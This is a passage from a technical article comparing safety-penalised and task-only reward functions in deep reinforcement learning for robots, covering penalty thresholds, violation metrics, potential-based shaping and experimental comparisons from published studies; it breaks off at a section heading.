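# Safety-embedded reward functions compared with conventional rewards for deep reinforcement learning robots

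## Task rewards, unsafe states and a fair comparison

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts itself so that actions followed by high rewards become more frequent. In deep reinforcement learning, the program adjusts itself by changing the weights of a neural network. Engineers use this method to train robots to walk, grasp and drive, usually in simulation first, and they specify the task mainly through the reward formula.

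A *task reward* depends only on how well the robot does its job, and has no term for collisions, falls or excessive force. A *safety-embedded reward* adds at least one term that depends on whether the robot is in a state its designer has forbidden, or on how near it is to one. Researchers have built such terms in several ways, and many report fewer accidents. But the robots in these experiments often differ in more than their rewards, so the reward may not have caused the drop.

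### The training loop

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a standard version of the problem in which a wheeled robot must cross a floor dotted with obstacles to reach a goal. One of its simulated robots is a small car with two driven wheels and a free-rolling third. The layout of the floor changes at the start of every run.

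Many times a second the robot's sensors supply a *state*: its speed and heading, the direction of the goal, the distances to nearby obstacles. The *policy*, here a neural network, turns that state into an *action*, which for this robot is the power to each wheel. The simulator then works out the next state and the reward. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. Training aims to raise the *return*, the sum of the episode's rewards with later ones scaled down:

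$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as the same reward received now.

Early in training, the policy is close to random and the robot hits things. Some of these collisions are unavoidable. Ray and colleagues note that standard methods with no model of the world and no store of past experience can learn about unsafe events only by continuing to encounter them.

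Four training algorithms recur in the experiments:

- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return of each action, and shifts the policy toward actions with higher predictions.
- TRPO (trust region policy optimization) improves the policy in steps small enough that the new policy stays statistically close to the old one.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) gets a similar restraint more cheaply, by clipping the benefit an update can gain from moving the policy far.
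- SAC (soft actor-critic) trains two critics on stored past experience and adds a bonus for keeping the policy's actions varied.

### The same reward with and without a safety term

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a faster benchmark that descends partly from Safety Gym, give a task reward that fits the wheeled robot well:

$$r_t = \alpha_{\text{dist}}\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) + \alpha_{\text{goal}}\, n_t$$

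Here $d_t$ is the distance to the goal after step t, $n_t$ is the number of goals reached at that step, and the two α's are weights. The robot earns a little for every centimetre of progress and a lump sum on arrival. Obstacles appear nowhere in the formula. The simplest safety-embedded version subtracts a constant λ at every step that ends in an unsafe state:

$$r_t^{\text{safe}} = r_t - \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{unsafe at step } t]$$

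where the bracket equals 1 if the robot is in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise.

An invented example shows what the extra term does. Suppose the goal is 4 metres away, the robot receives a reward of 1 per metre of progress and 10 on arrival, and γ is 0.99. The straight route crosses a hazard, a patch of floor the robot can drive over but should not. This route takes 20 steps and the detour takes 30. Without discounting, both routes have the same return, since the progress rewards add up to 4 on either path. With discounting, the straight route returns about 11.9 and the detour about 10.9, so the best policy under the task reward drives through the hazard. If the robot is on the patch from step 8 to step 12, a λ of 1 cuts the straight route's return to about 7.3, which makes the detour better. A λ of 0.1 cuts it only to about 11.4, so the best policy still drives through the hazard.

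Tomilin and colleagues plotted the path of a simulated robot whose PPO policy was trained on the task reward alone. It cut straight through hazards between goals and reached 33 goals in the episode. A policy trained with constrained reinforcement learning, which caps a separately counted safety cost, went around most of the hazards and still reached 31. The shortcuts gained only two goals, but the task reward did not penalize them.

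### Unsafe states and doomed states

An *unsafe state* is one that the designer has ruled out, such as contact with a wall. These states are usually easy to list but harder to avoid, because the robot can make the decisive mistake well before it reaches one.

A *doomed state* is one that is not yet unsafe but from which no action can prevent an unsafe state. For example, the wheeled robot might be heading for a wall at 2 metres per second, in a corridor too narrow to turn in, with brakes that can slow it by at most 2 metres per second every second. It needs v²/2a, or 1 metre, to stop. If it is still moving at full speed 0.6 metres from the wall, it will hit the wall about 0.4 seconds later at roughly 1.3 metres per second, even with full braking. At half the speed it would need only 0.25 metres and could stop in time from the same position. Identifying doomed states therefore requires the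 robot's speed as well as its position.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) states the distinction formally. It starts from a failure set, the states the robot must never visit, and defines the *viability kernel* as all states from which at least one controller avoids that set forever. A robot outside the kernel has already failed or will fail within finite time. A rule such as "never take an action whose next state is a collision" is therefore too weak. In the corridor, the rule permits every action until the last fraction of a second and then forbids all of them.

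Their definition assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result, which is not true on a wet floor. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) adapts the kernel to random dynamics by requiring that some policy avoid failure with probability one. This standard is strict because it excludes any state from which the robot has even a small unavoidable chance of skidding into the wall.

Reward design is difficult here because the corridor robot receives a penalty for contact several steps after the action that made contact unavoidable. The training algorithm has to trace the penalty back to the moment when braking would still have helped.

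### Counting violations

A *safety violation* is one entry into an unsafe state. There are several ways to add up violations, and they can give different answers about which robot is safer. In an invented example, two robots each train for 1,000 episodes and then run 100 test episodes with training switched off. Robot A crashes four times per episode for its first 300 episodes and then stops crashing. Robot B brushes an obstacle once in each of 600 episodes spread throughout training, and continues to brush obstacles during testing.

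| Measure | Robot A | Robot B | Safer robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions during training | 1,200 | 600 | B |
| Training episodes with a collision | 300 | 600 | A |
| Collisions in 100 test episodes | 2 | 40 | A |
| Hardest impact at test | 1.5 m/s | 0.1 m/s | B |

Every measure in the table appears in the literature. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022) reports violations per episode and the cumulative total since training began, and treats the total as its main criterion. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports the share of training episodes that exceed a cost limit and, separately, how far they exceed it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) reports both the violation rate at test and the number of violations in training. Bista's textbook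 *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the single largest violation.

Ray and colleagues prefer the *cost rate*, the total safety cost of training divided by the number of steps. Their cost is 1 for every step in which the robot does something unsafe, so a robot that enters a hazard once and stays there for 50 steps has one violation and a cost of 50. They set a limit of 25 on the average cost of a 1,000-step episode. Tomilin and colleagues use the same limit and call a policy safe when its cost stays below it, so a policy that counts as safe in these benchmarks can be unsafe for up to 2.5% of the time.

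Methods also swap ranks in real data, depending on how safety is measured. Ray and colleagues tested versions of PPO and TRPO that adjust the penalty weight during training, and scaled the results so that plain PPO scores 1. The TRPO version did better on the final policy's excess over the cost limit (0.018 against 0.026), but the PPO version did better on cost rate over the whole of training (0.245 against 0.265). These gaps are small, and with three runs per environment, more runs might close them. Tomilin and colleagues give a clearer example, in which a simulated humanoid had to walk without breaking a speed limit. All the constrained methods they tracked through training finished within the cost limit, but only one had stayed within it throughout, a difference that a table of final results would not show.

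Whether to count violations during training or at test depends mostly on where the training takes place. Crashes in a simulator cause no damage, so violations at test matter most for a policy that trains there and then moves to a real robot. When a robot learns on real hardware, violations during training also matter because collisions can cause damage.

Violation counts alone are not enough to compare methods, since a robot that never moves commits no violations. *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that under a heavy safety penalty, robots may wander locally instead of advancing. Its experiments therefore also count the trials in which the robots reach the target in time without colliding. In *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025), the method with the fewest cumulative violations was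 also the one that failed to learn the task.

### Three meanings of "conventional reward"

Papers that propose a safety-embedded reward usually compare it with a "conventional" or "standard" one, and the word covers three different things.

A conventional reward can be a task reward alone. *C-STEP* (2026) trains its baseline navigation agents on a reward of exp(−distance to target) at each step, with no collision term.

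A conventional reward can also mean a task reward plus a hand-tuned penalty. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trains a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars, and the baseline reward already includes a collision penalty. So Hao measures the benefit of starting the penalty before contact. A collision penalty alone is the same whether the arm passes a millimetre or a metre from the obstacle. Penalty baselines also vary widely. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two, with the penalty weight λ set to 1 and 1,000.

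In work closer to control engineering, the conventional reward is often for stability. The robot is rewarded for moving toward a chosen state and staying there, which for a balancing robot means upright and still. This discourages falls without an explicit penalty for them. But the reward has no boundary, so a lean just inside the recoverable range and one just outside it receive almost the same reward.

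A new reward that halves collisions compared with a task reward alone may be no better than a task reward with a well-chosen collision penalty. Claims of improvement over "conventional" rewards are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two was the baseline.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

An experimenter can attribute a change in violations to the reward only if nothing else differs between the two robots. The robots' returns are not comparable, because each is in the units of its own reward. Task success and violations therefore have to be counted separately from the returns, and in the same way for both robots.

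A fair comparison of two rewards starts with using the same algorithm and network for both. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and SAC on the same task rewards, with no safety term. SAC exceeded the cost limit on all four tasks they tried, including one where PPO stayed within it. A study that paired a new reward with PPO and the old reward with SAC could therefore have reported a safety gain on that task that the reward did not cause. Their comparison of plain PPO with PPO trained on reward minus cost isolates the effect of the reward much better. At the easiest difficulty level, plain PPO ended within the limit on two of eight tasks and the penalised version on seven. At the hardest level, plain PPO did so on none and the penalised version on two.

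*Training steps* should also match, though an equal number does not guarantee that both robots learn equally. In the same benchmark, both algorithms got 500 million steps, but SAC reused each stored step about 16 times on average. Unequal training lengths also distort any cumulative count, because the robot that trains for longer has more chances to crash.

In *C-STEP* an episode ends when the agent collides, so even agents with no collision term in their reward get feedback about safety. At 1 metre from the target the reward is about 0.37 per step. With γ at 0.99, an agent that could have stayed there indefinitely loses a return of about 37 by crashing, which amounts to a substantial collision penalty. If the reward is instead negative at every step, for example because it penalises distance from the goal, a crash stops further negative rewards, and crashing early can become the best policy.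 Two robots with different termination rules therefore have different safety incentives even when neither reward includes a safety term.

The *starting controller* matters because a robot that can already fly or drive has fewer accidents from the first episode on. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* controls for this in its experiment with a quadrotor, a small four-rotor drone. The penalty baseline and the proposed method both start from a policy that can already track a path, and they share task rewards, starting states and training seeds. However, the baselines leave out one module of the proposed method, so the reward alone does not explain the difference in results.

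The last condition, *tuning effort*, is probably the hardest to check from outside. Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clipping parameter, which is unrelated to safety, from 0.3 to 0.1. On a block-pushing task, the rewards of three constrained methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and they overtook a rival that had been ahead. Bista advises giving each method a comparable opportunity to do well, which need not mean identical settings. This seems right for penalties in particular, because a λ of 1,000 changes the scale of the rewards and may require a different learning rate. The comparison is also biased against the baseline if the experimenter chooses its settings for high return and the new method's for few collisions.

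Even with all of this equal, two runs of the same method differ by chance. Tomilin and colleagues measured this variation by repeating runs with different random seeds. With two runs, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the average score to either side of that average. With three runs this fell to 40%, and with five to 22%. On two of their tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from twenty because the first three scores happened to be close together.

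## How large a penalty must be for the best policy to be safe

For the wheeled robot and the hazard patch, the detour becomes the best route once the penalty exceeds about 0.21 per step, the value at which the two routes have equal returns. That threshold is easy to find with only two routes to compare, but a real robot has many, and a penalty large enough to rule out one shortcut may be too small to rule out another.

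In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a single finite penalty is large enough to make every optimal policy safe. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible return, and training may not find one.

### The threshold theorem

The theorem relates two problems. In the constrained problem, the designer wants the highest task return among policies that never enter an unsafe state. In the penalised problem, every policy is allowed, but when the robot enters an unsafe state, it loses p and the episode ends. The penalised problem is more convenient because any standard algorithm, such as PPO, can work on it directly.

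The theorem keeps the earlier assumption that an action in a given state always has the same result. It also requires a number T such that a robot in any doomed state fails within T steps, whatever it does. Under these conditions, there is a finite penalty p\* such that, for every p above p\*, all optimal policies of the penalised problem are safe from every state that is not already doomed and are optimal for the constrained problem. Raising p further does no harm in theory, because a safe policy never incurs the penalty and its return therefore does not depend on p.

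To estimate T for the robot in the corridor, suppose its top speed is 2 metres per second and it makes 20 decisions a second. The crash that takes longest to happen starts just inside the 1-metre stopping distance. With full braking, the robot reaches the wall almost a second later, so T is about 20.

Some standard models violate this assumption. In the inverted-pendulum model of walking, a robot just past the point of recovery can take arbitrarily many steps before it falls. Massiani and colleagues consider this an artefact of the model. They cite computations for similar models in which any walker that can avoid falling can also stop within two steps.

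### Deriving the threshold

The derivation compares the best that can follow a fatal step with the worst that can follow a safe one.

Start with a robot that is already doomed. It can collect at most T + 1 more task rewards. If $r_{\text{doomed}}$ is the highest task reward available in any doomed state, these add up to at most $r_{\text{doomed}}(1-\gamma^{T+1})/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty arrives no later than step T, so at least a fraction $\gamma^T$ of it survives the discounting. The return from a doomed state therefore satisfies

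$$V_{\text{doomed}} \le r_{\text{doomed}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^{T} p$$

Now go back one step, to the last moment at which the robot could have stayed safe. Let $r_{\text{out}}$ be the highest reward for a step into a doomed or unsafe state, and $r_{\text{in}}$ the lowest reward for a step that avoids both. Let $v_{\text{safe}}$ be the return of the best safe policy from the least favourable safe state. The fatal step is never optimal if

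$$r_{\text{out}} + \gamma V_{\text{doomed}} < r_{\text{in}} + \gamma v_{\text{safe}}$$

Putting the bound on $V_{\text{doomed}}$ into this condition and solving for p gives the threshold:

$$p^{*} = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[\, r_{\text{doomed}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{r_{\text{out}} - r_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - v_{\text{safe}} \right]$$

The bracketed term is an upper limit on what the robot can gain by failing, not counting the penalty. Dividing by $\gamma^T$ compensates for the delay between the fatal step and the penalty.

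Suppose task rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, the worst safe return is 0 and T is 20. A designer who knows nothing else about the task has to assume the worst about the individual steps: $r_{\text{doomed}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$ are 1, and $r_{\text{in}}$ is 0.

| Term | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Task rewards on the way to failure | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Extra reward for the fatal step, divided by γ | 1.0 | 1.1 |
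| Worst safe return | 0 | 0 |
| Fraction of the penalty left after 20 steps | 0.818 | 0.122 |
| Threshold p\* | 24.5 | 82.4 |

With γ = 0.9, distant rewards hardly affect the robot's return. The gain from failing drops from about 20 to about 10, because the later rewards on the way to the crash count for less. But the penalty comes at the end of that period and shrinks much more, to 12% of its undiscounted value, so the designer has to set it more than three times as high to get the same deterrent effect.

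The gap widens quickly as T grows. With 40 steps to failure instead of 20, the threshold rises to about 52 at γ = 0.99 and about 743 at γ = 0.9. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earlier of two bad states when one leads to the other. If the designer could recognise doomed states and apply the penalty and end the episode as soon as the robot entered one, T would be 0 and a penalty just above 2 would be enough at either discount factor.

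A higher γ is not always better, because it can raise the penalty needed. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which a robot drives along a shelf and loses 1 per second until it reaches the far end, 5 seconds away. If it drops off the near edge instead, it gains 1 per second during a one-second fall and then breaks. Time is continuous in this example, so a time constant τ replaces γ, and a reward τ seconds away keeps 37% of its weight. Their formula gives a penalty threshold of about 59 for τ = 0.2 seconds and about 4.2 for τ = 1.5 seconds. As τ grows further, the threshold rises toward 6. Without discounting, the safe route loses 5 and the fall gains 1, so the penalty must exceed 6 for the safe route to be better.

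### How the task reward affects the threshold

The shelf robot needs a large penalty partly because its task reward is badly designed, giving positive reward for falling and negative reward for driving safely. A reward that is positive only in safe states and negative only in doomed ones would not have raised the threshold.

Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that can fire a thruster toward or away from the planet, and fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They used a discount factor γ of 0.6, which heavily discounts future rewards. With a reward of 1 for resting at the target altitude and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero was enough to make the best policy safe, because a satellite that could no longer avoid failure could not earn any more reward.

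They then rewarded the satellite for being near the target altitude at any speed, which is closer to how engineers usually write rewards. The penalty had to be 111, because a satellite could earn reward while speeding through the target zone on its way to failure. In a third version, the reward was at most 0, with deductions for high speed and use of the thruster, and the penalty had to be 136. Some safe states required manoeuvres that incurred large deductions, and the satellite could avoid those deductions by failing.

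The ordinary progress reward from the previous section can have the same flaw as the altitude reward. If the goal is on the far side of the wall, the corridor robot earns reward for every centimetre it covers after it is too late to brake. A penalty of 100 may therefore be far more than one robot needs but too little for another with a different task reward, discount factor or number of decisions per second.

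The formula also requires quantities that designers rarely know, such as the longest time to failure. The penalty it gives is sufficient, but a smaller one may also work, because the most rewarding doomed state and the least rewarding safe state may be far apart.

### When the designer permits some risk

The theorem covers the case where the designer permits no failures, but many benchmarks permit some. Safety Gym, for example, has a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, and constrained reinforcement learning usually uses limits like this.

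Massiani and colleagues give a small example in which a penalty cannot replace a limit on risk. The robot has two actions. One keeps it where it is and earns nothing, and the other earns a reward of 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1, and the designer permits a discounted risk of at most 0.01. If the policy chooses the risky action with probability θ, its return and its risk are both 0.1θ, so the best permitted policy takes the risky action 10% of the time (θ = 0.1).

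With a penalty p, the quantity to maximise becomes

$$0.1\,\theta\,(1 - 0.1\,p)$$

For p below 10, this expression is highest at θ = 1, so the best policy always fails. For p above 10, it is highest at θ = 0, which is safe but gives up the reward the designer was willing to take a risk for. At exactly 10, the expression is zero for every θ, so all the policies are equally good, including the one the designer wants and the one that always fails.

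The critical penalty would still be 10 if the designer allowed a risk of 0.05 instead of 0.01, so adjusting p cannot produce a chosen level of risk in this example. Strong duality, a known result for constrained problems, guarantees that some penalty makes the desired policy one of the optimal ones, but a learning algorithm may pick a different one.

### The penalty as an exchange rate

Real robots slip, and their sensors are noisy, so even a good policy usually has some chance of failing. The size of the penalty determines how much that chance lowers the policy's expected reward.

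Suppose a short route is worth 10 and carries a 1% risk of a crash, in which case the robot earns nothing and loses p. A longer route is worth 8 and has no risk. The expected return of the short route is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01p, so the longer route is better only if

$$9.9 - 0.01\,p < 8 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > 190$$

If the risk on the short route were 0.1%, the penalty would have to exceed 1,990. Smaller risks require larger penalties, so no single penalty is large enough to rule out every risk. This is the main difference from the deterministic case, where a fatal step always leads to the full penalty.

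The penalty needed also depends on the difference in risk between the routes. If the longer route had a 0.9% risk, the penalty would have to be above about 1,970 to make it the better choice, and the robot would still crash nearly once in a hundred trips. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a penalty that minimises the probability of failure in such settings. This penalty is larger when the robot's actions have less influence on whether it fails.

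A designer who sets p at 190 has in effect decided that a gain of 2 per trip is worth one crash in a hundred trips. Designers may not realise they are making this trade-off. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated it for nine reward functions for self-driving cars, published between 2017 and 2020. For each, they worked out the return of a drive that reaches its destination, a drive that crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked. In seven of the nine, crashing halfway had a higher return than staying parked.

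They also calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked are equally good. If q is the probability of completing the trip, this is where

$$G_{\text{parked}} = q\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-q)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

With invented returns of 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −90 for a crash, q is 0.9, or nine completed trips for every crash. If each crash happens halfway through a trip, the car covers 9.5 trip lengths per collision, or 95 km if a trip is 10 km. Any policy that crashes less often than this has a higher expected return than staying parked. A designer who wanted at most one collision per 500,000 km would need a crash return of about −500,000.

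All nine rewards favoured driving over parking even for a policy that crashed more often than Knox and colleagues estimated for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Under the most cautious reward, this was true of a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. The human figure is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where crashes matter less. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, although nearly all of the papers used it in training. Correcting for these problems probably wouldn't change the conclusion, because a factor of 2,000 is so large.

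One reason for these low penalties is that a large penalty early in training can stop a car from learning. If the car crashes on every second trip and the penalty for a crash is 500,000, its best option is to stay parked, and it may never gather the experience it needs to improve. Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward, and all eight had adjusted it by trial and error until the policy was satisfactory. A penalty chosen this way partly reflects how well the car could drive at the time. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. Either seems better than leaving the penalty at a level chosen for a car that drove badly.

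### Why potential-based shaping cannot make an unsafe optimum safe

Designers also add terms to the reward to speed up learning, a practice called *reward shaping*. Careless shaping can change the best policy in unwanted ways. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded the program for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

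Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, for example minus the distance to the goal. A step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When a potential-based term that rewards progress toward the goal is added to the reward function, the robot loses about as much reward by moving away from the goal as it gains by moving toward it. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a term leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential. They also proved that no other kind of added term can guarantee this without further assumptions about the environment.

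The reason is that the extra rewards cancel over an episode. Each step adds the potential of the new state, and the next step subtracts it again. Over an episode of T steps the discounted sum is

$$F_1 + \gamma F_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} F_T = -\Phi(s_0) + \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T)$$

Here $F_t$ is the extra reward at step t, and $s_0$ and $s_T$ are the first and last states. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, which depends only on where the robot started.

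This is a limitation for safety. Suppose the designer gives the hazard patch in front of the wheeled robot a potential of −5, and all other states 0. At γ = 0.99, the robot loses 4.95 when it drives onto the patch, then regains 0.05 for each further step there and 5 when it leaves. The discounted total is zero, so the straight route through the hazard keeps its higher return.

When a collision ends the episode, no later step can offset the loss in potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the potential must therefore be zero in such states. If the designer sets it to −100 instead, the sum above gains a term of −100γ^T for every episode that ends in a crash. This term is a fixed penalty and, like any other, can change the optimal policy.

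If the best policy under the task reward is unsafe, a potential-based safety term cannot correct it. A reward based on the change in some quantity from one step to the next, as some rewards built from Lyapunov functions are, may be potential-based, so it is worth checking.

Shaping can still change how many violations occur during training. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, adding a potential-based term has the same effect as starting from different estimates of how good each action is. Shaping can therefore reduce trial and error a lot if it provides better starting estimates, or increase it if the estimates are poor.

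Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured this with a PPO agent in a small grid world. The agent has to find the single gap in a line of lava, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Since the potential must be zero once the episode ends, stepping into the lava halfway along raises it from −0.5 to 0 and gives the agent an immediate bonus of about 0.5. The best step toward the goal gives about 0.12. The agent still does better over a whole episode by reaching the goal, because only the goal gives the task reward. Early in training, however, this potential more than doubled the number of deaths in the lava.

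The shaping also did not make learning detectably faster, although a potential based on the shortest walkable path did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar changed only the reward between conditions and ran each condition with ten random seeds, so the shaping very likely caused the extra deaths.

The gain in learning speed can also be small on more complex robots. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) found only a marginal gain for a humanoid. The main benefit was that the results depended less on the exact weights of the shaping terms, which made the terms easier to tune.

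### Optimal policies and trained networks

The threshold theorem does not carry over directly to a policy learned by a neural network. The proof relies on the value of each state being independent of the others, so that a large penalty can lower the values of doomed states without affecting those of safe ones. A network uses the same weights for all states, so an update that lowers the estimate for a doomed state can also lower it for a neighboring safe state. Massiani and colleagues left open whether any finite penalty is enough in this case.

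Very large penalties also make training harder. *CSPO* (2026) warns that they can amplify the variance of the gradient, the estimated direction in which to adjust the network, and lead to overly cautious policies. Suppose 1% of episodes end with a penalty of 1,000. The penalty alone gives the returns a standard deviation of about 100, so the algorithm would need thousands of episodes to detect that one route is worth 2 more than another. In practice, it is therefore sensible to use the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe, although the theorem allows any larger one.

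Some algorithms also aim for something other than the highest return. SAC's bonus for varied actions is the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, multiplied by a weight α called the temperature. With this bonus, the optimal policy chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(q(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

where q(s,a) is the best achievable return after taking action a, including later entropy bonuses. This is never zero, so even a fatal action keeps some probability under any finite penalty. If there are two actions and the fatal one is worth 5 less than the safe one, the policy chooses it 0.7% of the time at α = 1 and 27% of the time at α = 5.

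In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and other co-authors show that a weaker form of the theorem still holds. A large enough penalty can push the probability of each fatal action below any level the designer chooses. Above some finite penalty, the policy's most likely action is always safe. The required penalty grows with the temperature, and in their grid-world tests a high enough temperature overcame any fixed penalty.

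An engineer can run the same trained policy by drawing its actions at random from these probabilities or by always taking the most likely action. Random draws can cause failures that always taking the most likely action avoids. Two studies that choose actions differently may therefore report different violation counts even if their rewards are identical.

The entropy bonus can also push the robot away from unsafe states, because fewer safe actions are available near them and a policy that avoids failure earns less entropy there. *Viability of Future Actions* tested this on a simulated pendulum with a penalty of 90 for tipping past 90°. The task reward favored a lean of 40°, which the motor was too weak to hold. All the trained policies leaned toward the target but stopped short of the point where failure became unavoidable. With the penalty unchanged, raising the temperature made the policies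 stay closer to upright and withstand stronger random disturbances without failing, even though training had included no disturbances.

The same study trained a one-legged hopping robot with a penalty of 500 for unhealthy states. Higher temperatures again made the robot more resistant to disturbances but slowed its gait. In some cases it learned to stand still and collect the part of the reward given for staying healthy.

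## Fixed penalties for entering an unsafe state

A fixed penalty is the easiest safety term to add to a reward. As with the wheeled robot, the designer subtracts a constant λ whenever a step ends in an unsafe state, so the reward is $r_t - \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{unsafe at step } t]$. The penalty is the same for a light touch as for a crash at full speed. It is zero until contact, however fast the robot is approaching, so the robot has to learn from its collisions when to brake.

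### How a collision changes earlier decisions

Most of the algorithms used on robots keep an estimate V(s) of the return to expect from each state. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, sets out the standard update. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves V(s) toward a target y:

$$y = \begin{cases} r + \gamma V(s') & \text{if the episode continues} \\ r & \text{if the episode ends at } s' \end{cases}$$

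The corridor robot from the first section shows how this update passes a penalty back to earlier states. At 2 metres per second and 20 decisions a second, the robot covers 0.1 metres per step, and it must start braking 1 metre, or 10 steps, before the wall. If λ is 10, γ is 0.99, the task reward is zero, all estimates start at zero, and each update sets the estimate equal to its target, the first crash changes only the estimate for the last state before the wall, from 0 to −10. On the second crash, the state before that one gets a target of 0.99 × −10, or −9.9. The penalty takes about ten crashes to reach the last state in which braking would still have helped, where the estimate becomes about −9.1. Until then the robot's behaviour hardly changes, because once it is too close to stop, every action leads to the wall and none looks much better than another.

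Practical algorithms need fewer crashes than this. SAC replays stored steps many times, so one recorded crash can lower the value estimates of many earlier states. PPO adds up rewards over many steps, so a penalty counts at once against all the actions leading up to the crash, including harmless ones. Both algorithms still need a crash to learn from, so a robot with no model of its environment may violate safety constraints early in training, as *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (2019) notes.

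### The same robot arm with and without a penalty

*Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots* (Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test of a fixed penalty, in which a simulated industrial arm learned to push a square peg into a hole with 1 millimetre of clearance. The arm could touch the board, but a contact force above a set limit counted as a collision and ended the episode. One term of the reward was 200 for completing the insertion and −10 for a collision. In the comparison runs, the collision penalty was zero, while the algorithm (SAC), the 50,000 training steps and the rule for ending episodes stayed the same.

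They tested eight policies. Four sent their commands to an admittance controller (A), which makes a rigid arm yield to contact as if it were mounted on springs. The other four used a parallel controller (P), which combines position control with force control. The number in each policy's name is how many values the policy sets at every step.

| Policy | Collisions without penalty | Collisions with penalty | Reduction |
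|---|---|---|---|
| A-8 | 455 | 326 | 28% |
| A-13 | 408 | 350 | 14% |
| A-13pd | 462 | 300 | 35% |
| A-18 | 457 | 451 | 1% |
| P-9 | 369 | 187 | 49% |
| P-14 | 206 | 121 | 41% |
| P-19 | 392 | 183 | 53% |
| P-24 | 337 | 219 | 35% |

The counts are averages over three training sessions. Across the eight policies, the penalty reduced collisions per session by 31%, from 386 to 267. The published percentages are larger because Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues divided each difference by the count with the penalty, so P-19's 53% reduction was reported as "−115%".

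The penalty also made learning faster. A-13pd reached returns of +100 after about 12,000 steps with the penalty, but took as many as 20,000 without it. The returns are not strictly comparable because the rewards differ, but the comparison is biased against the penalised policy, whose return includes deductions for collisions. The speed-up makes sense for this task. A collision ends the episode before the peg can go in, so the policy can learn from the penalty which actions lead to failure long before it completes its first insertion.

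Only the penalty differed between the two rewards, so it probably explains most of the drop in collisions. The size of the drop is less certain. Both rewards also gave more reward for lower contact forces, so even the arm trained without the penalty had some incentive to be gentle. Because a collision ends the episode, an arm that crashes quickly also goes through more episodes in 50,000 steps and has more chances to crash. The difference in collisions per episode might be smaller.

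The choice of controller mattered at least as much as the penalty. Adding the penalty to the admittance policies lowered their average from 446 collisions to 357. Without the penalty, the parallel policies averaged 326, and P-14 had fewer collisions than any admittance policy with the penalty. Researchers who introduced a penalty and a new controller together could easily have credited the penalty with the controller's effect.

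Even a penalty that works does not prevent every collision while a robot trains on hardware. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues used the penalty in all their training on a real arm. Over 20,000 steps of training to fit a metal ring onto a bolt, A-13pd collided 34 times on average and P-14 collided 45 times.

*The One RING* (2024) reports a similar effect for indoor navigation, with a policy trained on many randomly sized robot bodies. Its reward already discouraged collisions indirectly, because each step carried a small penalty and collisions wasted steps. Adding a collision penalty of 0.1 reduced the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03%. It also raised the share of collision-free episodes from 46.90% to 60.57%, though the robot still hit something in about four episodes out of ten.

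### A penalty of 1 and a penalty of 1,000

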